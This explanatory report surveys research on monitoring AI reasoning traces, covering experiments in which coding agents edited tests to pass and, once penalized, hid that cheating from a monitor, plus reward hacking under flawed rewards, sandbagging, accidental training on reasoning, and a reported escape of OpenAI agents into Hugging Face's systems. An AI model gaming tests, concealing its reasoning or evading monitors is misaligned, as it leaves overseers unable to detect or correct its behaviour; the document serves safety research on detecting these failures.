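Baker and colleagues also explain why an agent might be so open about cheating. Once it has written that a problem looks hard and that it might skip some tests, it is more likely to skip them than to fix the problem properly. If skipping the tests earns a reward, training makes the agent more likely both to write that sentence and to skip tests. An agent that learns to cheat may therefore also learn to write about it, as long as nothing penalizes the writing.

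### Putting the verdict into the reward

If a monitor can recognise reasoning that leads to cheating, a developer might hope to stop the cheating by penalizing that reasoning. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less capable agent in the same kind of coding environment. They made cheating easy to do and detect by letting the agent edit the tests and the testing software, although the prompt told it not to. They counted a run as cheating if the final code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This measure misses other tricks, such as writing the expected answers into the code, but their inspection suggested that editing the tests was the exploit the agent learned most easily.

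The monitor was again GPT-4o, this time reading only the reasoning. One agent was rewarded for passing the tests, and the other only for passing them without triggering the monitor.

The agent with the ordinary reward cheated more and more as training went on, and it became more explicit about what it was going to do. As a result, the monitor's recall was almost perfect by halfway through training, even though nobody had improved the monitor.

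Throughout training, the penalized agent produced more genuine solutions than the ordinary one and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall on its runs fell to nearly zero. The researchers would have called the penalty a success if they had looked only at genuine solutions and overall cheating.

In the paper, low and high "optimization" refer to earlier and later points in the same training run, with the same penalty throughout. Early on, the penalized agent solved more problems than the ordinary agent and did not cheat more, and the concealment developed later.

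Baker and colleagues also tried leaving the monitor out of training and using it as a filter afterwards. The agent attempted a problem up to 32 times, and the filter accepted the first attempt that the monitor didn't flag. By the middle of training, the ordinary agent often failed to produce an acceptable attempt because it cheated so often and wrote about it. The penalized agent almost always produced one, but from about a quarter of the way into training, its accepted attempts were increasingly likely to be cheats, while the rate for the ordinary agent stayed low. A developer using the filter would therefore get a clear warning when the ordinary agent fails to produce an answer, but could unknowingly accept a cheat from the penalized agent.

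OpenAI published an example of each kind of reasoning. The ordinary agent writes that it can make the testing software skip every test, and then does so. The penalized agent writes a long, rather disjointed passage about why a counter might be going up when it shouldn't. It considers several repairs, mentions near the end that the test might be adapted, and then deletes the test's only visible check. Anyone who looks at the action log would see the deletion. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such simple hacks could go unnoticed only because this monitor never saw the actions. They expect complicated hacks to be harder to hide, which is consistent with the necessity argument.

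The paper also points out that a monitor can fail either because the reasoning no longer contains the information or because the monitor can't read the form it's in, as a monitor that can read only English would fail on a trace in French. If a different monitor succeeds on the same text, the information was there, but if every monitor fails, nobody can tell which of the two is the cause.

### Why the words can go and the cheating stay

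The penalty applies to what the agent writes. The table shows which attempts earn a reward under each rule.

| What the agent does | What it writes | Ordinary reward | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the code | Ordinary reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Cheats | A plan to cheat | Yes | No |
| Cheats | Reasoning that looks harmless | Yes | Yes |
| Fails the tests | Anything | No | No |

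An agent that has been cheating openly can regain its reward either by fixing the code or by leaving the incriminating sentence out of its reasoning, and training reinforces both. When the agent can't solve the problem, leaving out the sentence is much easier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 1,000 attempts that pass the tests. In 370 it repairs the code, in 600 it cheats openly, and in 30 it cheats behind reasoning that looks harmless. The monitor catches the 600 and misses the 30, so its recall is about 95%. With the penalty in place, only the other 400 attempts earn a reward, and 30 of them are cheats. Cheating among rewarded attempts has dropped from 63% to 7.5%, but the monitor detects none of the cheating that remains. More training makes both kinds of rewarded attempt more common, and if the hidden cheats are easier to produce than genuine repairs, their share will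 grow. This selection effect would produce the same pattern as the experiment, with improvement first and concealment later, even if the agent had no intention of deceiving the monitor.

Baker and colleagues could see the change because they had a separate measure of cheating. A developer without one would see only that the monitor had stopped raising alarms, which would also happen if the agent had stopped cheating. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator thezvi turns this into a rule that developers should never train on whatever they use to find out whether a model is misbehaving.

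This conflicts with an older idea about safe training. Many researchers had thought it safer to reward good reasoning at each step, because rewarding only the outcome can teach a model to reach right answers by bad methods. The research group Ought called that approach "safety by construction". Baker and colleagues reply that including a monitor's judgment in the reward is a way of supervising the reasoning, and that in their experiment it made the reasoning less informative. They want developers to keep at least part of the reasoning free of such rewards.

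OpenAI accordingly advised against strong pressure on the chain of thought, and researchers from several laboratories soon jointly supported that position. Developers still have commercial reasons to apply such pressure, because raw reasoning can contain material that breaks a company's usage policies and long reasoning costs money. OpenAI suggests that a separate model could write a cleaned-up summary for users, which would solve the policy problem. It offers no substitute for the savings from shorter reasoning or for the performance gain that the penalty produced. Baker and colleagues call giving these up a "monitorability tax".

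A developer can also change what the agent gains by hiding something. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes new training environments that penalize the model for actions such as giving itself extra access or deleting things to get around an obstacle. The environments give no reward for completing the task. This removes the advantage in the third row of the table, because a hidden violation gets the agent no more reward than an honest refusal.

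The same report includes a test of how repeated feedback weakens a monitor. Anthropic took records of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be harder to detect. After a single rewrite, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still triggered the monitor often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model had up to ten attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hostile because it doesn't train against this monitor. Such training would supply far more than ten rounds of feedback, so the difference between the two conditions still shows why the monitor must not be part of the training reward.

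### Pressure that nobody puts on the reasoning

Keeping the monitor out of the reward doesn't remove all the pressure on the reasoning. Baker and colleagues worried about their own practice of patching the bugs that the monitor flagged. Any hacks it missed went on earning rewards, so over time the process might favour hacks with harmless-looking reasoning. They had found no evidence of this, but it would be the same selection effect as training against the monitor, only slower. They list other indirect pressures, such as length penalties and ratings from users who have seen a summary of the reasoning.

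Even a reward based only on the final output can change the reasoning. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori and colleagues attribute this partly to the same model writing both, as Yan and Hewitt explain in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Training the output to avoid certain subjects adjusts the same parameters that produce the reasoning, so the reasoning can start to avoid them too. The reasoning also shapes the output. If traces that don't mention a hack tend to lead to answers that don't mention it, rewarding those answers will also reinforce those traces.

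Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that concealment learned in this way can carry over to tasks the model never saw in training. They trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores. They instructed the models to ignore the leak but gave them more reward for using it. In some runs they also penalized reasoning that revealed use of the leak, and in others they penalized only a summary, written after the reasoning, that revealed it. In both cases the models then exploited leaks in a new kind of task, and a monitor flagged little of their reasoning. Some models also endorsed a user's dangerous medical belief, and their reasoning didn't show why.

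These experiments show that the effect can occur, but not how common it is in ordinary training. The carry-over was less consistent when the leaked information appeared in plain prose instead of inside special tags. None of the exploits needed written reasoning, so the models could carry them out just as well without it.

### A flawed reward is enough

Yan and Hewitt's own study, from October 2026, removes the monitor and the penalties. For each of three tasks, they wrote a reward that matched the task's purpose and a flawed one that favoured something else. They trained one copy of a model on each reward, using two open models from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA. The combined score in the table accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms, and a perfect monitor would get 1.

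| Task | Correct reward favours | Flawed reward favours | Hacking after training on the flawed reward | Combined monitoring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Staying within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging two responses that people liked equally | Equal scores | A higher score for the one by Google's Gemini | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Programming | Passing every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

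On average, the copies trained on the correct reward engaged in hacking 5% of the time. The monitor read the prompt, the reasoning and a statement of the task's purpose, and it flagged only 18% of the hacking runs. In the writing task, some outputs were three times the length limit, though the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. In the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini.

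In the programming task, the result depended on how much the model wrote. Some traces contained a draft of the program, where the monitor could find the faults itself. In other runs the reasoning shrank to a phrase such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to check. Replacing a weak monitor with a stronger one raised the combined score by only 0.09 on average, and not at all for judging.

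Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model reasons about what is in its prompt, and the prompt doesn't describe the reward. Their finding goes further than Duzan and Cooper Stickland's, in which the passing remarks that influenced the model were in the prompt, where a monitor could look for them. The influence in Yan and Hewitt's work came entirely from training and showed only in what the model did.

Yan and Hewitt repeated the writing task without the word limit in the prompt, to check whether the models had been silent because following the flawed reward meant disobeying that limit. The average combined score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. One model became easier to monitor, because it listed so many topics to cover that the monitor could predict a long answer.

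Baker and colleagues' ordinary agent also trained on a reward it could exploit, with no penalty on its reasoning, yet it became more explicit about cheating as training went on. The most likely explanation is that tampering with the tests took planning, whereas writing at greater length or favouring one company's model does not. The programming result fits this explanation less well, since writing a program that fails only some tests seems like it should take thought. The studies also used different models and kinds of task, so nobody has tested the explanation directly.

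"Degrades" in Yan and Hewitt's title may also suggest more than they measured, since it implies that the models were once open about the hack. Their scores stayed low as hacking increased, which shows that the models never revealed it. A monitor with access to the outputs would have done much better on the writing task, where it could count the words. It would have struggled more with the judging task, because a single biased score looks like an ordinary opinion.

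### Reasoning that reached the reward by mistake

A developer that decides not to put training pressure on the reasoning can still do so by accident. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it doesn't train against monitoring of the reasoning, with two exceptions. First, it had used earlier models' chains of thought to filter some training data from those models. Second, a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task during training). The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the reasoning reached a preference model, which scores text by how good it seems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

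Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how the finished model reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In a test that asked the model to carry out a hidden side task, it succeeded undetected in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models. The report doesn't link this increase to the error, and more capable models might do better on such a test anyway.

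Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports two earlier cases. In one, a separate error exposed reasoning to the reward in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes (less than 0.01%), mostly near the end of training. In the other, Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to the reward, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether it wanted to prevent this.

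Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that the larger error should have been easy to find. It suggests checking 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of missing the error would be about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error, so Redwood proposes an automated test for that one, which changes only the reasoning in a finished run and checks whether the reward changes.

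Redwood also credits OpenAI with apparently having kept its models' reasoning out of the reward. But in May 2026 OpenAI published *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, by Carroll and colleagues, on its alignment blog, so Anthropic is not the only developer that has had to deal with the problem.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that training on outputs contributes more to this than the accidents do. He thinks the models don't distinguish sharply between thinking and answering, so pressure on one affects the other. Nobody outside the companies can check this without access to the training. Anthropic identifies another indirect influence. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older models, which had learned from even older ones, and some of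 these older models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model could inherit this reticence even if its own rewards never depended on its reasoning.

Redwood expects such pressure to affect mostly how inclined a model is to think out loud, rather than what it must write to solve a hard problem. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview relies on the same distinction. The company has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It claims only that Mythos Preview probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about subjects that its text doesn't legibly discuss. It also notes that subtle sandbagging may not need much such reasoning.

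### Training models to disclose

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) find that obfuscation arises when a reward for the reasoning conflicts with a reward for the output. In Baker and colleagues' second experiment, the reward favoured cheating in the output but punished writing about it in the reasoning. If that conflict is the cause, some kinds of training should leave monitorability unharmed or even improve it.

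Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined earlier reports that this happens in the early stages of training on problems whose answers a program can check. They confirmed the effect for some models and training data. Varied data and examples of following instructions were critical, and a model could get better at reasoning without getting easier to monitor.

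Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and closer attention to the prompt, rather than to the model relying more on what it writes. Closer attention to the prompt should help a model mention a hint in the prompt, but it wouldn't obviously help it mention a preference learned from a flawed reward, which the prompt doesn't contain. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also finds that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the written steps affect the answer or let a reader check it. Adding a reward for those two properties improved both without lowering accuracy.

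Other researchers train models directly for disclosure. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models don't mention the biases in their prompts. In 2025, they rewrote reasoning traces to state how a cue had influenced the answer and trained models on them, aiming to make the models disclose when a cue leads them to hack a reward. According to Yan and Hewitt, this requires the developer to know in advance what kind of hack to expect. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning to Be Monitored* that the tests of whether disclosure generalizes mostly used cues similar to those in training.

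Yan and Hewitt try to remove the need to know the hack beforehand. They collect outputs from a training run together with the rewards they earned, and ask another model for several guesses about what the reward favours. They give each guess to an untrained model and keep the one that raises its reward the most. Then they restart training with that guess added to half the prompts, and train the model to produce the resulting reasoning even when the guess isn't in the prompt. The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85% on average. After this training, one programming model wrote that it needed to produce a buggy solution.

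The method made the hacking visible but reduced it only slightly, from 87% of the time to 79%. It also caused false alarms. In the judging task, models trained on the correct reward now wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged them for it.

Fu and colleagues, at Yale, tried three ways of teaching models to explain how something added to the prompt affected their decision. In two of them, the teacher is a copy of the model given extra guidance. The third is reinforcement learning with a monitor in the reward, which produced concealment in Baker and colleagues' experiment. Unlike Baker and colleagues, Fu and colleagues separately check what the model did and base the reward on whether its reasoning matches.

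| Does the answer show the behaviour that the added text encourages? | Does the reasoning give the added text as a reason and commit to the behaviour? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +4 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
| No | No | 0 |

Concealment now lowers the model's score. But a model that deceives someone and explains why scores 4, while one that ignores the pressure and answers honestly scores 0. A developer who used this rule on real tasks would need to check that it wasn't teaching the model to misbehave more often.

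In one example, the model has to advertise a privacy app that secretly collects its users' data. According to the prompt, downloads may suffer without an emphasis on privacy. The original model wrote that it must refuse to deceive people for downloads, then promoted the app's privacy anyway. After each kind of training, the model's reasoning linked the choice to the pressure for downloads. Three monitors made a total of twelve judgements on each version's reasoning. They flagged the original in one and each trained version in all twelve.

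The average score rose in all 27 combinations of three small and mid-sized models, three monitors and three methods. The gains ranged from almost nothing to about 30 points out of 100, but scores on some individual tasks fell considerably.

Fu and colleagues also show that the usual way of calculating such scores can make them too high, because a model may do what the added text encourages for other reasons. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 50 of 100 runs with the added text and in 10 of 100 without it, so that the text caused about 40 of the 50 cases. If the monitor flags 30 of the 50, all 30 might be among those 40, which would make recall 75%, or only 20 might be, which would make it 50%. The usual calculation gives 75%. Even with the lower estimate, scores rose in 26 of the 27 combinations.

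In all of these tests, the researchers placed the influences in the prompt. Fu and colleagues didn't measure whether their models would disclose a reward hack learned in training, or whether they would still be open if instructed to hide something.

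## July 2025: the multi-laboratory case for keeping reasoning readable

Four months after OpenAI showed that penalizing an agent's reasoning can hide its cheating, 41 researchers published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, about the value of readable reasoning and how developers might lose it. Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, were the lead authors. Their co-authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, METR, Redwood Research and elsewhere. Four other people endorsed the paper: Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic. Everyone signed as an individual, so the paper doesn't state any company's policy.

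Its main claim is that monitoring the chain of thought works well enough to deserve investment alongside other safety methods, although it will miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does.

### Need and habit

The paper gives two reasons to expect readable reasoning. One is the necessity argument, that a transformer needs its chain of thought as working memory on hard tasks. According to the paper, a model would likely need to plan acts such as secretly copying itself out of a company's servers so extensively that it would have to write some of the planning down. The paper leaves open whether the most serious harms in general need difficult reasoning. An agent that already has permission to delete a hospital's records, for example, needs very little reasoning to delete them.

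The other reason is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. This habit is a weaker basis for monitoring, because a change in training could remove it and a model that knew about the monitor might override it. According to the paper, nobody knows how much of monitors' success so far came from need and how much from habit. When OpenAI's coding agent wrote "Let's hack", it may have needed the words to plan the hack, or it may just have written them out of habit.

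The paper also argues that a reasoning model's chain of thought deserves more trust than the step-by-step answers of earlier chatbots, because training rewarded those answers for looking helpful and harmless but mostly doesn't score the chain of thought.

Brendan Long disputed this when *Chain of Thought Monitorability* was announced on the forum LessWrong. He noted that a user can simply ask Claude to reason in Spanish about an English question, or to reason its way to a wrong answer, and it will. He argued that neither should be so easy if training had shaped the reasoning only to reach correct answers, and concluded that the pressure to please users affects the reasoning too. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the paper's senior authors, replied that nothing rewards good grammar in the reasoning either, yet models write grammatically by default. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, responded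 with a passage of an OpenAI model's reasoning written in broken fragments, and Shah accepted that pressure to shorten the text can destroy its grammar. Later experiments on how training the output changes the reasoning support Long's concern, but they don't affect the necessity argument, which Shah said mattered much more to him.

For interpreting a clean trace, the paper's most important limitation is that monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety" when a task doesn't require written reasoning, although it can detect some misbehaviour. The paper warns that relying on monitoring in these cases could create a false sense of safety.

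### Four ways to lose it

According to the paper, reasoning could drift away from legible language as developers do more reinforcement learning. Earlier chatbots learned almost entirely from text that people had written or rated. Reasoning models learn much more from rewards that depend only on the result, and those rewards don't favour readable English. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) identifies two restraints on this drift. Developers typically penalize a model for moving too far from how it wrote before reinforcement learning, and the model must still produce answers that people can understand. Even so, testers had already found OpenAI's o3 using words in non-standard ways. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the multi-laboratory paper, Korbak said it was unclear how much such wording hampers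 monitors.

Developers can also put pressure directly on the reasoning, for instance by rewarding it for being short, inoffensive or logically valid. Baker and colleagues had already shown the danger of penalizing incriminating text. The paper doesn't call for a ban, because rewarding good reasoning might make models safer or help people supervise work whose results are hard to check. Developers may even use direct pressure to counter drift. According to Schulz, DeepSeek trains its models to keep their reasoning in a consistent language. He warns that penalizing everything suspicious or incomprehensible could encourage a model to hide meaning in text that reads normally, which would be worse for a monitor than obviously strange text.

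The paper also lists indirect pressure, such as pressure from shared parameters or from patching the flaws a monitor finds. When the paper came out, these mechanisms were plausible but mostly unmeasured, because the experiments by Drori, Hadida and their colleagues came later.

New architectures could remove the need for written reasoning. Schulz describes two early designs. Hao and colleagues fed a model's final internal state back into its first layer, so that it could take a reasoning step without choosing a word. Geiping and colleagues ran a model's middle layers several times before it wrote each token. Either change weakens the necessity argument. In the earlier invented example, a model with 100 layers needed at least four passes, with three written tokens between them, to do a 350-step calculation. If it could loop through all its layers four times before writing anything, it would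 have 400 steps available, enough to finish the calculation.

Korbak called this probably the most worrying threat. In October 2025 both designs were still small demonstrations, and nobody had shown that they could match the best models.

### What the paper asks for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* asks developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and methods in system cards, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version. If it adopted an architecture without readable reasoning, it might explain the decision in the system card. A large improvement in a model's behaviour could still justify a small loss of monitorability.

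The paper makes no recommendation about showing raw reasoning to users. Users might notice and report problems, but embarrassing passages would also give the company a reason to train the reasoning to look respectable.

For researchers, the most pressing task is better measurement. Most faithfulness tests used simple questions and couldn't show whether a model needed its written reasoning or produced it out of habit. The paper proposes measuring how readable the reasoning is, what a model can do without it, whether changing it changes the result, and how often a monitor catches misbehaving agents. It also discusses how good a monitor must be before anyone relies on it, which accuracy alone can't settle. Many false alarms may be acceptable if the developer can easily have the model try again, and a monitor with excellent scores on ordinary runs may still be useless against an agent that is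 trying to evade it. The paper therefore suggests having a team attack the monitor, as well as building monitors that can question the agent.

### From a monitor to a safety case

The paper does not settle when a developer could rely on monitoring as a main protection. One way to decide is to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them.

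The easiest safety case to make is that a model simply can't cause a catastrophe. Schulz expects this to become untenable as models improve, and proposes an argument with two premises in its place:

1. The model can't carry out the dangerous act without written reasoning.
2. If the model does use written reasoning for the act, a monitor will catch it.

The reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful for this to work. It can contain irrelevant steps or false explanations, as long as the model can't reason about the dangerous act without the monitor detecting it. The argument covers one danger at a time, so a developer would need a separate one for each route to catastrophe, and a different kind of argument for any route that requires no written reasoning.

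A simple calculation combines the two premises. Let *n* be the chance that the model can do the act without writing out its reasoning, and *m* the chance that the monitor misses an attempt when the model does write it out. If the model always acts silently when it can, and every attempt the monitor misses succeeds, the chance of an undetected success is *n* + (1 − *n*)*m*. With invented values of 2% for *n* and 5% for *m*, this is about 7%. If *n* rises to 20%, the chance is 24%, and it would still be 20% with a perfect monitor.

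### Can the model do it without writing?

To check this, evaluators can run their usual tests of dangerous abilities while preventing the model from writing any reasoning. According to Schulz, they will overestimate what the model can do without reasoning if it works through the problem in its reply instead, and underestimate it if they fail to bring out the model's full ability. For example, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested gained nothing from a row of dots, but Schulz cites a later experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler text did help.

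Underestimating what a model can do without written reasoning is the more dangerous error, and a model could cause it on purpose by sandbagging. The argument is therefore partly circular, because the developer wants to use written reasoning to detect whether a model is holding back, but must first trust that the model really tried on a test with no written reasoning to inspect.

The test result also goes out of date with each new model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, according to which the set of tasks the model can do without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". A developer could therefore no longer rely on an earlier model's safety case for the premise that the new model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, though the premise may still be true.

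### Would the monitor catch it?

For this premise, Schulz favours the approach of Emmons and colleagues, who gave models increasing help in evading a monitor and recorded when they succeeded. With enough reinforcement learning against the monitor, models evaded it completely. How much help an evaluator should allow depends on the monitor's purpose. If it is a safeguard for a model in public use, Schulz argues that a single prompt that enables evasion is enough to defeat the safety case, because the model may encounter similar text on its own. If developers use the monitor only to look for bad tendencies before release, the standard can be lower because they can control the model's inputs.

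An evaluator would also need to know whether the model's ordinary training had put as much pressure on its reasoning as the experiment did. Schulz considers a rigorous comparison of the two an open problem. Sandbagging could spoil this test too, since a model might hide its ability to evade.

In March 2026 the evidence looked favourable. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its 10,000-character chains of thought when instructed to. OpenAI took such low scores as a sign that models might also be unable to obfuscate their reasoning to evade monitors. By September, however, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control than its predecessors. Low scores were also only partly reassuring, because the passing remarks that Duzan and Cooper Stickland studied escaped monitors most easily when the model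 had not been told to hide anything.

Monitors have since faced harder tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran the replay, so the result is weaker evidence than a live detection. In September, a model reached the internet during training, and the system, running live, flagged it within 15 minutes.

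Both results support monitoring in general more than they support reading the reasoning, because the system also examines tool use and the model's internal activations. They also show that recall on monitored runs isn't enough for a safety case, which must also establish that the monitor covers the runs that matter.

### OpenAI's version

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for reinforcement learning itself. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three pillars: alignment training to reduce misbehaviour, containment to stop a model from escaping, and monitoring to detect what goes wrong. Monitoring is one of three protections in this proposal, whereas Schulz's argument fails if the monitor fails.

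Several of the proposals would protect the records. Automated graders wouldn't see the model's reasoning, agents couldn't alter stored transcripts, and developers would track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology news report, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

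The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought that, if fully implemented, OpenAI's proposals would be far ahead of existing practice, but wasn't sure they would be enough. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and was evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment.

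### What developers adopted by early 2026

The position paper's ideas appeared in industry guidance within about six months. On 27 January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published a brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Its recommendations on training and architecture go further than the paper's, but both are qualified with "all else equal".

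| Subject | Position paper, July 2025 | Frontier Model Forum brief, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Publish them in system cards | Publish them as appropriate, once standard tests exist |
| Training the reasoning | Study which pressures do harm, and weigh the costs | Prefer not to train it to "look nice" |
| Architecture | Consider monitorability, and document a decision to give it up | Prefer designs that need written reasoning, until other methods give similar insight |
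| Showing raw reasoning to the public | No recommendation | Declines to recommend it, to avoid pressure to sanitise the text |

The brief also allows that future research might favour supervising the reasoning even if this makes it harder to monitor. A developer could follow the brief and still train on the reasoning or adopt a less readable architecture if it judged the benefits large enough.

Reporting changed more visibly. OpenAI published its set of monitorability tests in December 2025. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first to compare monitors with and without access to the reasoning as part of a standard release. It was also the first OpenAI system card to report how well a model can control its chain of thought. Korbak welcomed discussions of monitorability in system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

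Such reports are still hard to compare. Davies and Bearman reviewed what the three companies had disclosed by mid-October 2026 against five indicators: outside access to the reasoning and architecture, readability, faithfulness, the monitor's detection rate, and the benefit of reading the reasoning as well as the actions. Each indicator had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. The companies also used different tests and definitions. Outsiders couldn't reproduce most of the results because they lacked the raw reasoning. METR obtained access to it under agreed terms for a pilot assessment in early 2026, so limited access is feasible.

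OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies against grading a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, and both have broken them by accident. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that the evidence had made it less concerned about its own accidents, and it kept the policy. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The accidents show that a company can sincerely adopt such a policy and still fail to follow it, which is a reason for outside checks even when nobody doubts a developer's intentions.

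### The objection that the norm binds nobody

Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, predicted in the LessWrong discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers would break a rule such as "don't optimize against the chain of thought" as soon as doing so became substantially useful. He compared such a rule to the older preference for rewarding good reasoning steps, which lost support once rewarding results produced better models. He thought the paper was wise to recommend that developers weigh the downsides instead of following a fixed rule.

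Shah disputed the history. He recalled only five to ten people at Google DeepMind who had favoured rewarding reasoning steps for safety reasons, while many at OpenAI had opposed it to keep pressure off the chain of thought. But he roughly agreed with Hilton's conclusions. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, said the paper "doesn't commit anyone to anything", but valued it for making the danger common knowledge. He thought a line was worth defending even if companies eventually crossed it, because a delay would help.

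Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, treat keeping models' reasoning readable as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers did it, but a developer that did it alone could lose to a rival with a cheaper, less readable design. The amount of coordination needed depends on the "monitorability tax", which they define as the developer's overall cost compared with the benefit to society. The options they describe range from voluntary agreements to national rules and international treaties. They also want governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance before those are needed.

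Nobody has measured the whole tax. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports one part of it, which is that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity OpenAI monitors. That figure covers the whole monitoring system, including the parts that inspect activations. It doesn't include what a developer gives up by turning down a more capable architecture or a profitable training method, which is the loss that would tempt a developer to abandon readable reasoning.

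GPT-6 Astra was an early test of reputational pressure. OpenAI disclosed that the model was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors, drew considerable criticism, and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. The position paper had recommended such disclosure, but it did not call for developers to hold back every model whose monitorability score fell.

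OpenAI has since proposed shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed set levels of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, the company wants the criteria for the first level to focus on monitorability because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A shared requirement would address the fear of losing to less careful rivals, but OpenAI left open who would enforce it.

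## From mid-2025: reading the records of long tasks for shortcuts and cheating

Organisations that test AI agents have to decide whether each high score came from real work. Long runs produce more text than people have time to read, so evaluators usually screen the records automatically and then have people read the suspicious ones. METR and AISI have described how they do this. METR staff also spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 reading the records of agents that had broken into Hugging Face.

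### Choosing which runs to read

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two ways of finding suspicious runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR looked for abnormally high scores. This doesn't work on HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, because scores are capped at 1 and a run that cheated can score the same as a perfect solution. For HCAST, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the agent's outputs, point out suspicious steps and estimate how likely it was that the agent had cheated on purpose. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs before METR counted them.

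A high score can only reveal cheating that worked. After OpenAI's o3 got suspicious scores on three groups of RE-Bench tasks, METR read every o3 run in those groups. It found far more cheating than the scores had suggested, because many attempts to cheat had failed.

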